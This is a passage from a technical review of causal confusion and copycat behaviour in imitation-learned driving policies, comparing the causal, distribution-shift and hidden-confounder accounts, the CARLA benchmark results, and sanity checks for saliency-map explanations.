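The paper contains no driving experiment, and its evidence from driving comes from earlier work such as the Grand Theft Auto table. The search also depends on separate, meaningful inputs. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's three inputs with a random rotation, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with policy execution and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. This matters for driving because a street scene is much harder to break into separate factors than a game of Pong.

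Expert queries look more suitable for a car than policy execution, because running bad policies in traffic to score them would be dangerous. But expert queries failed in the only experiments that used images. De Haan and colleagues suspect that agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for reward. The remaining option is policy execution, which for driving would require a simulator and a trustworthy score.

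### Feedback without a confounder

Spencer and colleagues agree that the imitation policies fail in this way but dispute that confounding is the cause. Judea Pearl's textbook on causal inference defines two variables X and A as confounded only if p(A | do(X)) differs from p(A | X). Here X is the policy's input and A is the expert's action. Spencer and colleagues argue that the two probabilities are equal in these experiments because the policy observes everything that influences the expert.

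The brake-light figures illustrate the critics' point. The gap between 90% and 10% appears only when one considers the light without the road. In frames with a pedestrian, the expert always brakes, whether the light is on or off, and switching the light by hand changes nothing. A policy whose input includes both the pedestrian and the light has all the information it needs.

Behaviour cloning would recover the expert's policy if it had unlimited recordings of every combination of inputs and the network could represent the expert exactly. In practice some error ε remains. Spencer and colleagues argue that this error "concentrates unevenly". In their account, the network comes to rely on features that predict the expert's action very well, and the policy's own actions then feed back into those features. They attribute the fault to distribution shift made worse by this feedback.

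How severe the problem is depends on whether the network can represent the expert's policy and on C, the upper limit on how many times more often the learned policy encounters any situation than the expert did.

| Regime | Can the network represent the expert? | Did the expert meet every situation the policy reaches? | What is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not decisive, given enough data | More recordings and a flexible enough network |
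| Goldilocks | No | Yes, if only rarely | The existing recordings and a simulator |
| Hard | No | No | An expert who answers questions |

Let u be the largest loss a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. Plain behaviour cloning keeps the T²ε bound, or TCuε if that is smaller. DAgger lowers the bound to uTε. In the earlier example of 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, cloning could make up to 10 mistakes. If C is 10 and u is 1, the bound drops to 1 for cloning and 0.1 for DAgger.

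For the middle regime, Spencer and colleagues propose ALICE, a family of methods that achieve a bound of the same order as DAgger's without new answers from the expert. In one version, a simulator runs the current policy, and the program estimates for each recorded frame the ratio of how often the policy meets such a situation to how often the expert did. It then retrains the policy, weighting each frame by its ratio.

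The brake light example shows when reweighting works. If the light lags the brake by a frame, a pedestrian appears with the light off in 10 recorded frames, whereas the policy that copies the light would face that combination in all 100. Weighting those 10 frames ten times as heavily in training corrects for the difference. If the light comes on in the same frame as the brake, the recordings never contain that combination, so the ratio between the two frequencies is infinite and there are no frames to reweight. Someone then has to ask the expert what to do in that situation.

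Spencer and colleagues support their view by testing plain behaviour cloning on seven standard control tasks, using 25 expert runs for each. On the simulated robot Hopper it scored 3,258 against the expert's 3,554, and on another, HalfCheetah, 4,605 against 4,487. The weakest result was 3,353 against 4,186, on a four-legged robot called Ant. They also report repeating experiments in which others, including de Haan and colleagues, had found that behaviour cloning performed poorly, and getting reasonable results with stronger optimisation and different networks.

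If that holds for the planted cue, it is strong evidence that a causal graph isn't needed. But the benchmarks were so easy that ALICE had no room to improve the results, so only theorems support it. None of the seven tasks involves traffic, and Spencer and colleagues call for harder benchmarks that behave more like real driving.

The critics concede one important point to de Haan and colleagues, which is that a policy will do badly even with infinite data if something it cannot observe influences the expert.

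### Causes the policy cannot see

Hidden influences on an expert's actions are common in driving. A human driver hears sirens and makes eye contact with a cyclist, and a simulator's expert reads positions directly from the program. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) worked out what happens when a model imitates such an expert from its history of actions and observations.

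The smallest example Ortega and colleagues give has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, so in the recordings an opened box always contains the prize. A model trained on these recordings, but not told where the prize is, picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside. In symbols, p(prize in box 1 | opened box 1) = 1, although p(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = ½. Ortega and colleagues call this mistake self-delusion, because the model treats its own action as evidence about the world.

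Suppose a human driver slowed down for a siren that wasn't recorded. A policy that receives its own recent motion as input can learn to treat recent braking as a sign that there is a good reason to brake. If it later brakes by mistake, it can treat that braking as the same sign and keep braking.

A second example, with five slot-machine arms, shows how the mistake sustains itself. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. An imitator that doesn't know which arm is best pulls arm 3. If it treats this pull as the expert's, the odds of arm 3 being best, against any other arm, go up by a factor of 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the arm then pays nothing, the odds are multiplied by 0.25/0.75 = ⅓. They have still doubled overall, even though the failure to pay was evidence against arm 3. If the imitator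 instead treats the pull as an intervention, the factor of 6 drops out and the odds fall to a third of what they were.

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty rounds for each imitator. The imitator that treated its own pulls as evidence settled on the best arm in one run and mostly on a wrong arm in the other two. The other imitator had found the best arm by the end of each run.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, ran a similar five-armed problem for 2,000 steps and averaged over 100 trials. They found that a small change in the expert's error rate or in the noise in the feedback can determine whether an imitator trained only on demonstrations ever finds the right arm. When it fails, it forever repeats its first random pick, which is right one time in five. An imitator that does not treat its own actions as evidence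 succeeds whenever the feedback carries any information.

The next experiments used simulated running robots. For HalfCheetah, the expert knew the target speed, while the learner received only a signal that it was running too slowly or too fast. Giving the learner the last five steps of history sharply reduced its performance with behaviour cloning, even though the history should have helped it work out the target. Performance did not decline as sharply with DAgger.

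This is the closest controlled parallel to the Grand Theft Auto table, and here the problem begins with missing information. The game's navigation system presumably also had information that the camera image lacks. If so, the result that de Haan and colleagues offered as evidence of causal misidentification fits the hidden-cause account at least as well.

DAgger helps in both accounts, but for different reasons. Ortega and colleagues point out that DAgger's advantage under ordinary distribution shift shrinks as the network gets better at predicting the expert. When there is a hidden cause, a more flexible network or more data does not remove the bias.

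Ortega and colleagues also explain why recordings cannot replace the expert's answers. If the model picks an action during training that differs from the recorded one, the rest of that recording no longer applies. Splicing in another recording that begins with the model's action could teach the wrong lesson, because that recording might have a different hidden cause. Even a dataset containing every possible sequence would have this problem. They leave learning from recordings alone as an open question, though they expect the effect to be negligible where the observations already reveal what the expert knew.

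According to *A Survey on Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Zhang and colleagues gave a complete graphical criterion for whether imitation is possible when there are unobserved confounders. The criterion requires a causal diagram, and nobody has one for city traffic.

### Noise that neither driver nor policy observes

The expert is also unaware of some influences. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) give the examples of a drone pilot flying in a steady wind and a driver whose car has sticky brakes. They agree with Spencer and colleagues that the 2019 examples contain no confounder, and study a case that does.

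In their model, a disturbance pushes the vehicle and also alters the next recorded action. For example, a gust might blow a car to the right. Let X be the car's distance to the right of the lane centre, Z the part of that distance left over from its earlier position, and U the effect of the gust, so that X = Z + U. The driver corrects by half the distance, but the gust is still pushing, so the recorded steering to the right is Y = −0.5X + U. If Z and U are independent and have equal variance, ordinary regression of Y on X gives a slope of exactly 0, and a policy cloned this way would not correct for the car's position.

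The remedy, from econometrics, is to use an instrument Z, a quantity that affects X but is unrelated to U. Here, Z is the car's earlier position. Dividing the covariance of Z and Y by that of Z and X gives −0.5, the driver's true response. Swamy and colleagues extend the idea to neural networks with two algorithms, one that can use a simulator and one that needs only recordings. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes that the approach relies on a strong assumption, that the noise is added to the action.

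Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, put both kinds of hidden influence into one model:

aₜ = π_E(sₜ, vₜ) + wₜ

Here aₜ is the recorded action, π_E is the expert's policy and sₜ is the recorded state. The expert sees vₜ, but the recording lacks it, and nobody sees the noise wₜ. A policy needs history to guess vₜ, but that history also contains traces of earlier noise, so cloning from it reproduces the noise along with the expert's intentions.

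Shao and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that noise from more than k steps ago is unrelated to the present noise. Their algorithm, DML-IL, learns to generate the latest k steps from the history before them, then fits the policy to the generated steps. They tested it on a toy problem of pricing airline tickets and on three simulated robots, with 40 expert runs of 500 steps. In the ticket problem, behaviour cloning, with or without history, did little better than a random policy. DML-IL came closest to the expert. Its advantage shrank as k grew, and at k = 20 it did about as well as a method that ignores vₜ, because events from 20 steps back hold little information about the present.

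The user has to supply k, and Shao and colleagues admit that data generally cannot confirm it. They ran no driving experiment. A driver's hesitation in heavy traffic may last much longer than a gust of wind, and a policy that receives only a second or two of past motion may have no history old enough to use.

### The same fault or different ones

Part of the dispute is about wording. When the policy observes everything that matters, "it relies on a nuisance variable" and "it relies on a feature that shifts once the policy drives" can describe the same network. The expert-query search of de Haan and colleagues also collects much the same data as DAgger (the expert's answers in situations that a learner got itself into). Its practical advantage is that it needs fewer answers. The terminology has not settled since. Shao and colleagues concede that the 2019 paper implicitly assumes no hidden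 variables, but they still model its spurious correlation as a hidden confounder. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025), a thesis on the wider topic, treats hidden confounders and distribution shift as separate problems.

The accounts do disagree about what would repair a given policy.

| Change | Wrong graph (de Haan and colleagues) | Feedback (Spencer and colleagues) | Hidden cause (Ortega and colleagues) |
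|---|---|---|---|
| More recordings and a better network | May fail, since the cue stays correlated | Enough if the network can then represent the expert | Not enough |
| Expert answers in the policy's own situations | Enough to pick the right graph | Enough | Enough, and in general necessary |
| Removing past motion from the input | Enough if past motion is not a cause | Breaks one feedback loop, may cost accuracy | Stops the false inference, but also stops the policy from inferring the cause |

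The easiest experiment, suggested by the top row, is to keep the inputs the same, add data and model capacity, and see whether the gap between the policy's performance on recorded driving and its performance when actually driving closes. If it does, no causal graph was needed. A persistent gap is harder to interpret, because either a hidden cause or situations missing from the expert's demonstrations would leave the gap open.

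The 2019 model fits driving worst in its treatment of speed. Good drivers use speed to decide how to act, so the correct graph keeps an arrow from speed to action, yet a policy can still rely on speed too heavily. Because arrows in the graph are either present or absent, it cannot represent using speed less. The feedback account allows for this, since reweighting the frames can change how much the network relies on speed without removing it.

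The accounts also differ in what an explanation method could reveal about a policy. An attribution map can in principle mark the dashboard light, but it can't mark a siren that the recording lacks. In the siren's case, it could at most mark the policy's own past braking, which was good evidence of a reason to brake as long as a human was doing the braking.

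## Cars that stay stopped and policies that copy themselves, 2019 to 2022

De Haan and colleagues ran no driving experiment, but Codevilla and colleagues published one the same year. They cloned an expert in the CARLA simulator and found that some of the policies stopped the car, for instance at a red light, and never started it again. They called this the inertia problem. In the recordings, a car that is standing still nearly always stays still in the next frame, so low speed predicts "no throttle" very well. A policy that receives the speed as an input can learn this rule. Once it has stopped the car, the speed input is zero, the rule gives no throttle, and the speed stays at zero.

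### NoCrash

The expert was a program that drove at 35 km/h on straight roads and about 15 km/h in turns, slowed for pedestrians within 15 metres, and stopped for those within 5 metres. The training set was 100 hours of this driving in one town and four kinds of weather.

To test the policies, Codevilla and colleagues built a benchmark called NoCrash. The car drives 25 routes in empty streets, regular traffic and dense traffic. An episode succeeds if the car reaches its goal within a time limit without a collision above a set force. Running a red light does not end the episode. The tests take place in the training town and a second town, in weather from training and in two new kinds of weather.

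They trained the same network on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, four times on each amount, with different random seeds. Most of the best results came from training on only 10 hours, especially in dense traffic and in new conditions. An episode counted as an inertia failure if the car stood still, without trying to use the throttle, for at least 8 seconds before time ran out. The share of these failures rose with the amount of training data.

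The inertia counts appear only in a plot, but an appendix lists the percentage of episodes that ended in each way for policies trained on 10 and 100 hours of demonstrations.

| Test conditions | Traffic | Success, 10 h | Success, 100 h | Time-outs, 10 h | Time-outs, 100 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | Empty | 97.3 | 96.3 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Training town and weather | Regular | 83.3 | 87.3 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
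| New town, familiar weather | Empty | 66.0 | 72.3 | 12.7 | 7.7 |
| New town, familiar weather | Regular | 49.7 | 49.0 | 12.0 | 10.3 |
| New town, new weather | Empty | 90.7 | 55.3 | 4.0 | 42.0 |
| New town, new weather | Regular | 56.7 | 42.7 | 6.0 | 28.0 |

With ten times the data, time-outs in empty streets, where the car had no traffic to wait for, rose from 4% to 42% in the new town and weather. Time-outs may also include cars that were slow or lost, so they only roughly approximate the inertia count.

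The large rise in time-outs appears only when both the town and the weather are new. In the new town with familiar weather, time-outs fell. If the policy relied more on its speed input whenever the image looked unfamiliar, the new town alone should have raised time-outs too. Chance may also play a part. The appendix figures average three runs of the benchmark, and Codevilla and colleagues show that two networks that differ only in their random seed can fail in different ways. One crashed into other vehicles more often, while the other tended to stop even when there was no danger.

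Their explanation for the harm from extra data is that most driving consists of a few simple behaviours, so additional hours add repeats of these much faster than rare events. This counts against the hope, from the feedback account, that more recordings and a flexible enough network will suffice, but doesn't refute it, since the extra hours all came from one town and the network stayed the same.

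In the new town and weather, the 100-hour policy stopped for no reason more often than the 10-hour policy, and it also crossed more traffic lights on red (78% compared with 64%). In the training conditions, it crossed fewer on red (27% compared with 47%).

The policy also reacted better to cars of more common models and colours, though Codevilla and colleagues give no figures for this bias. The network might be using a shortcut, braking for familiar paint colours, or it may have had too few examples of rare cars to learn to recognise them well.

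### A second output that estimates the speed

Codevilla and colleagues kept the speed input and tried to make the policy depend on it less. They gave the network a second output that estimates the car's speed from the camera image. Both outputs share image features, so training pushes those features towards visual signs of speed, such as free space ahead, curves and the state of a traffic light. The driving output can then use these signs as well as the speed reading.

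In the new town and weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% in empty streets, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. In the training conditions, the rate rose from 92% to 97%, from 72% to 83% and from 28% to 42%, respectively. The dense-traffic result in the new conditions varied by about 8 points between runs, so that gain is uncertain.

The improvement in empty streets fits with more cars getting moving again. But the comparison covers only success rates, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from fewer stuck cars and how much from better image features in general. Codevilla and colleagues still saw cars get stuck and wrote that the extra output is not a final solution. This training doesn't prevent the network from using the speed input as before.

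### Inferring the last action from images

Even without a speed reading, a policy that receives several recent images can learn to infer its previous action from them and repeat it. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) named this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. The inertia problem is the special case in which the repeated action is standing still. They expect copying when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and past actions are easy to recover from the observations.

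The expert's actions in CARLA are correlated from one frame to the next. In the 100 hours of recordings, the squared change in action between consecutive frames is below 0.001 in 68.8% of frames and 0.1 or more in only 9.0%, according to *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022).

A rough rule for when training will favour copying comes from Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*. Let ε be the fraction of frames in which past actions fail to predict the expert's next one, and count each such failure as an error of 1. Then training prefers copying whenever

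error of the best-driving policy on the recordings > ε

Suppose the expert waits at a red light for 30 seconds, recorded at ten frames a second, and then drives off. Copying is wrong in one frame out of 300, so ε is about 0.003. A policy that relies on the light but misclassifies it in one frame out of 100 has an error of 0.01, three times as large, although only this policy would ever drive off. Wen and colleagues concede that the argument is not fully rigorous, because some other policy might drive better than the copying policy and also have a lower error.

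### Erasing the past in half the examples

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) had already tried to keep a Waymo planner from copying the car's past motion. They trained it on about 60 days of expert driving on real roads. Its input is a top-down drawing that includes a trail of dots marking the car's positions over the last 8 seconds. They warned that the network could "cheat" by extending this trail. It might learn to stop at a stop sign only when the trail shows the car already slowing down, and would then never stop when it drives itself.

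Their remedy, past-motion dropout, erases the trail of past positions in half of the training examples and leaves only the car's current position. In those examples, the network has to predict the expert's next move from the rest of the picture.

All five versions of the planner that Bansal and colleagues compared include the dropout, so they didn't measure its effect. All five did well in simple simulated tests with stop signs and red lights. But the version with dropout and none of the later additions sometimes got stuck behind a parked car, and it recovered in none of the 20 trials that started with its own car out of position in the lane. The final version, whose training also included disturbed paths and penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, hit the parked car in 10% of trials, compared with about half for the others. Bansal and colleagues had also removed long stationary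 stretches from the recordings, which by itself weakens the link between being stopped and staying stopped.

Dropout trains the network to drive without the trail, but in principle it doesn't prevent copying when the trail is present. Because the input shows whether the trail is missing, the network can learn to use the road in examples without the trail and to copy in the rest. The trail is always present when the planner drives, so the planner could still copy then.

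### An adversary that looks for the last action

The method that Wen and colleagues proposed in 2020 tries to remove the previous action from the network's internal features:

1. An encoder turns the recent observations into a list of numbers, eₜ.
2. A decoder predicts the expert's current action, aₜ, from that list.
3. Another network, the adversary, receives the list together with aₜ and tries to work out the previous action, aₜ₋₁.
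4. Training adjusts the encoder so that the decoder succeeds and the adversary fails.

The adversary receives aₜ because consecutive actions are so similar. An encoder that had to hide everything about the previous action would also have to discard much of what predicts the current one. An adversary that already has aₜ can gain only from information about aₜ₋₁ that aₜ lacks, so training pushes the encoder to remove only that information.

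The method also includes an information bottleneck. The encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each number, and the decoder receives a random draw from that range. A penalty grows as these ranges depart from a standard normal distribution, which makes every bit of information costly to pass on. The whole objective, for encoder E, decoder F and adversary D, is

min over E, F, max over D of 𝔼[ℓ(F(eₜ), aₜ)] + λ · KL(p(eₜ) ‖ N(0, I)) − α · ℓ(D(μₜ, aₜ), aₜ₋₁)

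Here ℓ is the prediction error, μₜ is the list of means, KL measures the departure from the standard normal distribution N(0, I), and λ and α are the weights on the bottleneck and the adversary.

Wen and colleagues tested this on six simulated robots whose policies received joint positions but no velocities. On Walker2D, a two-legged walker, the reward rose from 592 for plain cloning with history to 1,296, compared with 2,428 for the expert. On Hopper, the adversary alone raised the reward from 293 to 683 but made the error in predicting the expert's next action on recordings about ten times larger, so choosing the policy with the lower error would have meant choosing the one with the lower reward.

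The 2020 experiments include no driving, and by the paper's own account the improvement on images was not yet significant. Later tests in CARLA support this.

### Giving more weight to the moments of change

Wen and colleagues took a simpler approach in 2021. They first train a small network ψ to predict the expert's next action from past actions alone, with no view of the road. Its squared error in each frame,

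APEₜ = (ψ(aₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₂, …) − aₜ)²,

is large where the expert does something that past actions did not foreshadow, such as driving off when the light turns green. For driving, they give the tenth of frames with the highest error five times the normal weight, and then train the policy as usual. That tenth then carries over a third of the total weight, so copying costs much more.

The results depend heavily on which frames get more weight. In dense NoCrash traffic, with the policy given its speed, this method completed 43.4 of 100 episodes, compared with 33.0 for plain cloning with history. Giving more weight to rare actions lowered the figure to 20.3, and repeatedly giving more weight to the frames the policy got wrong lowered it to 3.0. Too much weight on the change points also does harm, because the policy then learns too little from ordinary frames and sometimes can't keep to its lane. Noisy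 recordings could also be a problem, because a random twitch of the expert's controls looks like a change point.

### Predicting the change in the action

Chuang and colleagues use two networks. A memory network receives the current image and the six before it, and learns to predict the change in the action, rₜ = aₜ − aₜ₋₁. A policy network receives the current image and the memory network's internal features, and predicts the action itself. The policy network's errors don't update the memory network, so they can't train it to supply the previous action.

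The change is zero both during a long wait at a red light and at steady speed on a clear road. A feature that contains only "no change" therefore doesn't indicate whether to stay stopped or drive, so the policy network has to use the current image.

The formal argument concerns the information I that the memory features mₜ carry about the current action beyond what the previous action already gives:

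I(mₜ; aₜ | aₜ₋₁) ≥ H(rₜ | aₜ₋₁) − H(rₜ | mₜ)

H stands for uncertainty. The data fix the first term on the right. Training the memory network to predict the change lowers the second term, which raises the guaranteed minimum of the left side. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't guaranteed to remove all information about the previous action.

One of their own checks casts doubt on the explanation. They retrained the system with the memory network predicting the previous action itself, which it is supposed to leave out. The system still completed 47.0 of 100 episodes in dense traffic, compared with 52.0 for the proper version and 34.1 for plain cloning with history, so most of the gain doesn't depend on predicting the change in action. But splitting the system into two networks isn't enough by itself. When both networks received the full history and learned by plain cloning, the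 score fell to 23.7.

### Results in dense traffic

Both driving studies tested several remedies on the same 2019 network with the speed-estimating output. The table gives successful episodes out of 100 in dense NoCrash traffic. "Speed withheld" means the policy gets no speed reading and has to judge its speed from images.

| Policy | Wen and colleagues (2021), speed given | Wen and colleagues (2021), speed withheld | Chuang and colleagues, speed withheld |
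|---|---|---|---|
| One image | 42.7 | 9.2 | 13.1 |
| Several images, plain cloning | 33.0 | 25.7 | 34.1 |
| Dropout of past images | 34.0 | 25.3 | 35.6 |
| Adversary | 35.7 | 27.4 | 31.2 |
| Extra weight on change points | 43.4 | 36.8 | 41.9 |
| Predicting the change | – | – | 52.0 |
| DAgger, with over 100,000 expert answers | 35.2 | 28.3 | 42.7 |

Plain cloning with history scores 25.7 in one study and 34.1 in the other, so the figures can be compared only within a column. Dropout made almost no difference in any of the three columns, although these versions of dropout blank past camera images, whereas ChauffeurNet erases a drawn trail. The adversary helped slightly in two columns and hurt in the third.

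The results with the speed given are less encouraging for the change-point method than they look. Giving change points extra weight only brought the policy with history back to the level of a policy given one image and the speed. Wen and colleagues suspect that the benchmark is too easy to show the value of history, because in light traffic the car's own speed may be the main information a single image lacks. When they withheld the speed, both history and the extra weighting became useful.

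Predicting the change also reduced time-outs from 36 to 23 in 100 episodes and raised the share of traffic lights the car passed on green from 30.6% to 66.3%.

DAgger's modest scores are surprising because, under both the causal and the feedback accounts, expert answers in the policy's own situations should help. When given the speed, DAgger drove faster than the change-point method and had more collisions, 60 compared with 43 in 100 episodes. Chuang and colleagues suggest that dense traffic differs greatly from the training data, but neither study establishes why DAgger's scores were modest.

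### Dropping objects and choosing causes

*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) introduces OREO, which hides whole kinds of object during training instead of singling out the previous action. A compression network first assigns one of 512 codes to each region of the image, and regions that look alike, such as patches of background or the digits of a score, tend to share a code. Training then switches off each code with 50% probability and blanks every region that carries it, so the policy can't rely on any one kind of object always being visible.

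The motivating case is the game Pong. A policy cloned from the ordinary screen did badly once the researchers masked the score display, while a policy trained with the score masked did well on both screens. The researchers had not added this cue to the game, and masking it showed that the first policy relied on it.

In CARLA, with 150 expert demonstrations, OREO raised the success rate in navigation from 16.9% for plain cloning to 35.7%, and with moving obstacles from 18.0% to 30.0%. Ordinary dropout, which ignores objects, reached 30.4% and 26.0%, so about 70% of each gain came without grouping into objects. The driving tests don't show that the plain policy relied on a misleading cue. Because OREO works only on images, it can't hide a speed reading that the policy receives as a number.

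Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, tried to select causes explicitly. Their system works in four steps:

1. A compression network reduces a drawn view of the surrounding vehicles to 128 numbers.
2. A statistical test picks out the numbers whose past improves the prediction of the expert's future speed, a property known as Granger causality. Only two of the 128 passed, and both relate to nearby cars, mainly those in front.
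3. A small network predicts the next speed from the last three values of these two numbers.
4. A controller applies the throttle or the brake to reach the predicted speed, while an existing planner supplies the path.

A car counted as stuck if it was almost stationary for at least 15 seconds before the time limit. In the training town, 6% of 100 trips failed this way, compared with 40% and 42% for two earlier planners. In a second town the figure was 7%, compared with 30% and 43%. Collisions in the training town were also lower, at 14% compared with 25% and 35%.

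The causal selection doesn't seem to be why the cars got stuck less often. A version that skipped the test and used all 128 numbers got stuck even less, in 4% of trips in both towns, although it crashed somewhat more. A more likely reason is that the network that chooses the speed isn't given the car's current speed. But that can't be the full explanation, because another version also had no speed reading and still got stuck in 77% of trips in the training town. Its compression did less to separate the numbers from each other. A car that stays stopped is therefore not by itself proof that the policy relies on the car's own speed.

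Granger causality is also about prediction, so a cue that regularly changes just before the expert acts can pass the test without being a cause. Samsami and colleagues even build one such proxy into their system by leaving out the state of traffic lights, arguing that in busy towns another car is usually ahead at the light. A policy that stops because the car ahead has stopped will do well in those towns, but it has no cue to stop at a red light when it is first in line.

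### Could the measures of copying give a warning?

These studies measured copying in several ways. The errors below are in hundredths. The upper two rows come from Wen and colleagues in 2021, who gave the policy the car's speed, and the lower two come from Chuang and colleagues, who withheld it.

| Measure | Copying shows as | Plain cloning with history | Extra weight on change points | Predicting the change | Must the policy drive? |
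|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the policy's next action from its own past actions (expert: 1.60) | Low error | 0.97 | 1.19 | – | Yes |
| Policy's error where the expert changes action | High error | 4.81 | 3.73 | – | No |
| Error in reading the previous action from the policy's features | Low error | 4.83 | 5.04 | 7.50 | No |
| Share of "go" outputs that become "stop" when copies of the current image replace the past ones | High share | 40.9% | 23.0% | 16.2% | No |

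Wen and colleagues had used the measure in the top row in 2020. A policy is probably repeating itself if its actions are easier to predict from its earlier actions than the expert's are from the expert's own. Across their six robots, the policies that were more predictable relative to the expert also tended to earn less reward. But the measure requires letting the policy drive to collect its actions. This can be done in a simulator before a road test, but a car that never moves off would already be obvious in the simulator.

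The error at change points needs only recordings, and it corrects a misleading overall score. These are the errors on held-out recordings with the speed given, again in hundredths:

| Policy | All frames | Change points | Other frames | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image | 1.46 | 4.22 | 1.16 | 42.7 |
| Several images, plain cloning | 1.40 | 4.81 | 1.02 | 33.0 |
| Several images, extra weight on change points | 1.54 | 3.73 | 1.29 | 43.4 |

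Ranking the three policies by their error over all frames gives exactly the wrong order, while ranking them by their error at change points gives the right one. With the speed withheld, both rankings are correct. Adding past images gives the policy more information, so it should lower the error everywhere. Here it lowered the error in ordinary frames but raised it at change points, as copying would. An engineer could use this pattern as a warning sign that a policy is copying.

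The evidence for this alarm is thin. It comes from a handful of policies, two of which drive about equally well, and one of which was trained directly to reduce the error at change points. The alarm would also miss some stuck cars. A policy given one image and a speed reading may have the inertia problem too, so it is a poor baseline. The 100-hour policy of 2019 timed out mostly in a new town and new weather, but all the recordings came from the training town.

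Reading the previous action from a policy's features shows only that the features contain this information, and the policy may not use it. The figures for plain cloning and the change-point method are almost the same, 4.83 and 5.04, although the change-point policy completed eight more episodes out of 100.

Freezing the image history comes closer to testing whether a policy relies on it. Chuang and colleagues took frames in which the car was moving and the policy predicted that it would keep going, then replaced the past images with copies of the current one, as if the car had been standing still. They count every switch to stopping as an error because the current scene has not changed. This seems too strict because, with the speed withheld, past images are also the policy's only reliable evidence of how other cars are moving. If a car is close ahead, a frozen history suggests that it is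 standing still, and stopping may then be right. Restricting the test to frames with a clear road would remove most of this doubt.

None of these studies set a threshold for any measure and then used it to predict which new policies would fail. The measures also test only whether a policy relies on the previous action, so they would not have flagged reliance on the score display in Pong or a preference for common car colours.

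### Unsolved in 2022

The scores are of historical interest now, and some were behind the state of the art when they appeared. Chuang and colleagues note that other methods already did better in CARLA, and that they used the 2019 network to study copying rather than to set a record. Their best policy failed in about half of its dense-traffic episodes in its training town. In a new town it completed 25.7 of them, compared with 15.3 for plain cloning with history.

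The speed input remained the hardest part to handle. Chuang and colleagues withheld it, Samsami and colleagues kept it from the network that chooses the speed, and OREO can't be applied to it.

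## Whether heat maps reveal a shortcut nobody suspects

Researchers could not check whether the early driving heat maps were correct, because they had no independent record of what the networks relied on. Later researchers created known faults, either by damaging a network or by planting a misleading cue in its training data and confirming that the network used it. They then tested whether an explanation method, or a person using one, found the fault. The main studies of this kind used image classifiers, not driving policies.

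### Scrambling the weights

A heat map should at least reveal when a network has learned nothing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared each method's maps before and after. A map that hardly changes can't be showing what the network learned, so it can't help find faults there.

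Another test used networks trained on images whose labels had been shuffled. These networks memorised the shuffled labels for more than 95% of their training images but did no better than chance on new ones. A useful heat map should look different for such a network than for one trained on true labels.

| Method | After scrambling the weights | After shuffling the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Changes substantially |
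| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes, becomes more broken up |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Object's outline stays visible, signs become random | Digit stays visible, signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Changes, but still marks most of the digit |

Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU on the way back through the network. Its crisp maps had made it popular. But Adebayo and colleagues found that an edge detector, a standard filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and has no trained parts, produces strikingly similar images.

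This is a problem for the early driving maps, because the sharpest edges in a road scene include lane markings and the outlines of cars, which a good driver also watches. An edge detector would therefore pass for a sensible explanation. VisualBackProp would necessarily fail part of the weight test, because it ignores the fully connected layers, so scrambling their weights would not change its map.

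*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the test's outcome depends on the images and the task. On composite images with several objects, only one of which decides the label, both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed a modified test. Despite this criticism, researchers still use the original procedure. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies it to networks that locate objects, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the maps of a new classifier.

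A heat map can pass the weight-scrambling test even when the network relies on a shortcut. If a network brakes for the dashboard light, scrambling its trained weights would still change its map. The test can show that a map depends on the network, but not that anyone looking at the map would notice the light.

### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) deliberately gave a classifier a shortcut by training it to tell birds from dogs with every bird pasted onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. When they showed it the backgrounds without animals, it still named the matching animal 97% of the time.

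They then compared the maps of 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that marks only the background, using structural similarity, which scores how alike two pictures look and equals 1 for identical ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two below 0.08. With a more lenient ideal, weighted by each method's own map of the empty background, all 15 scored between 0.78 and 0.98. One method rose from 0.075 to 0.98, so a single method's score can depend heavily on the choice of ideal. Still, most of the maps marked the background.

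The same study also tested whether people act on such maps. In it, 54 people played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. The table gives median ratings. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

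| Model | Gradient maps | SmoothGrad maps | Integrated gradients maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

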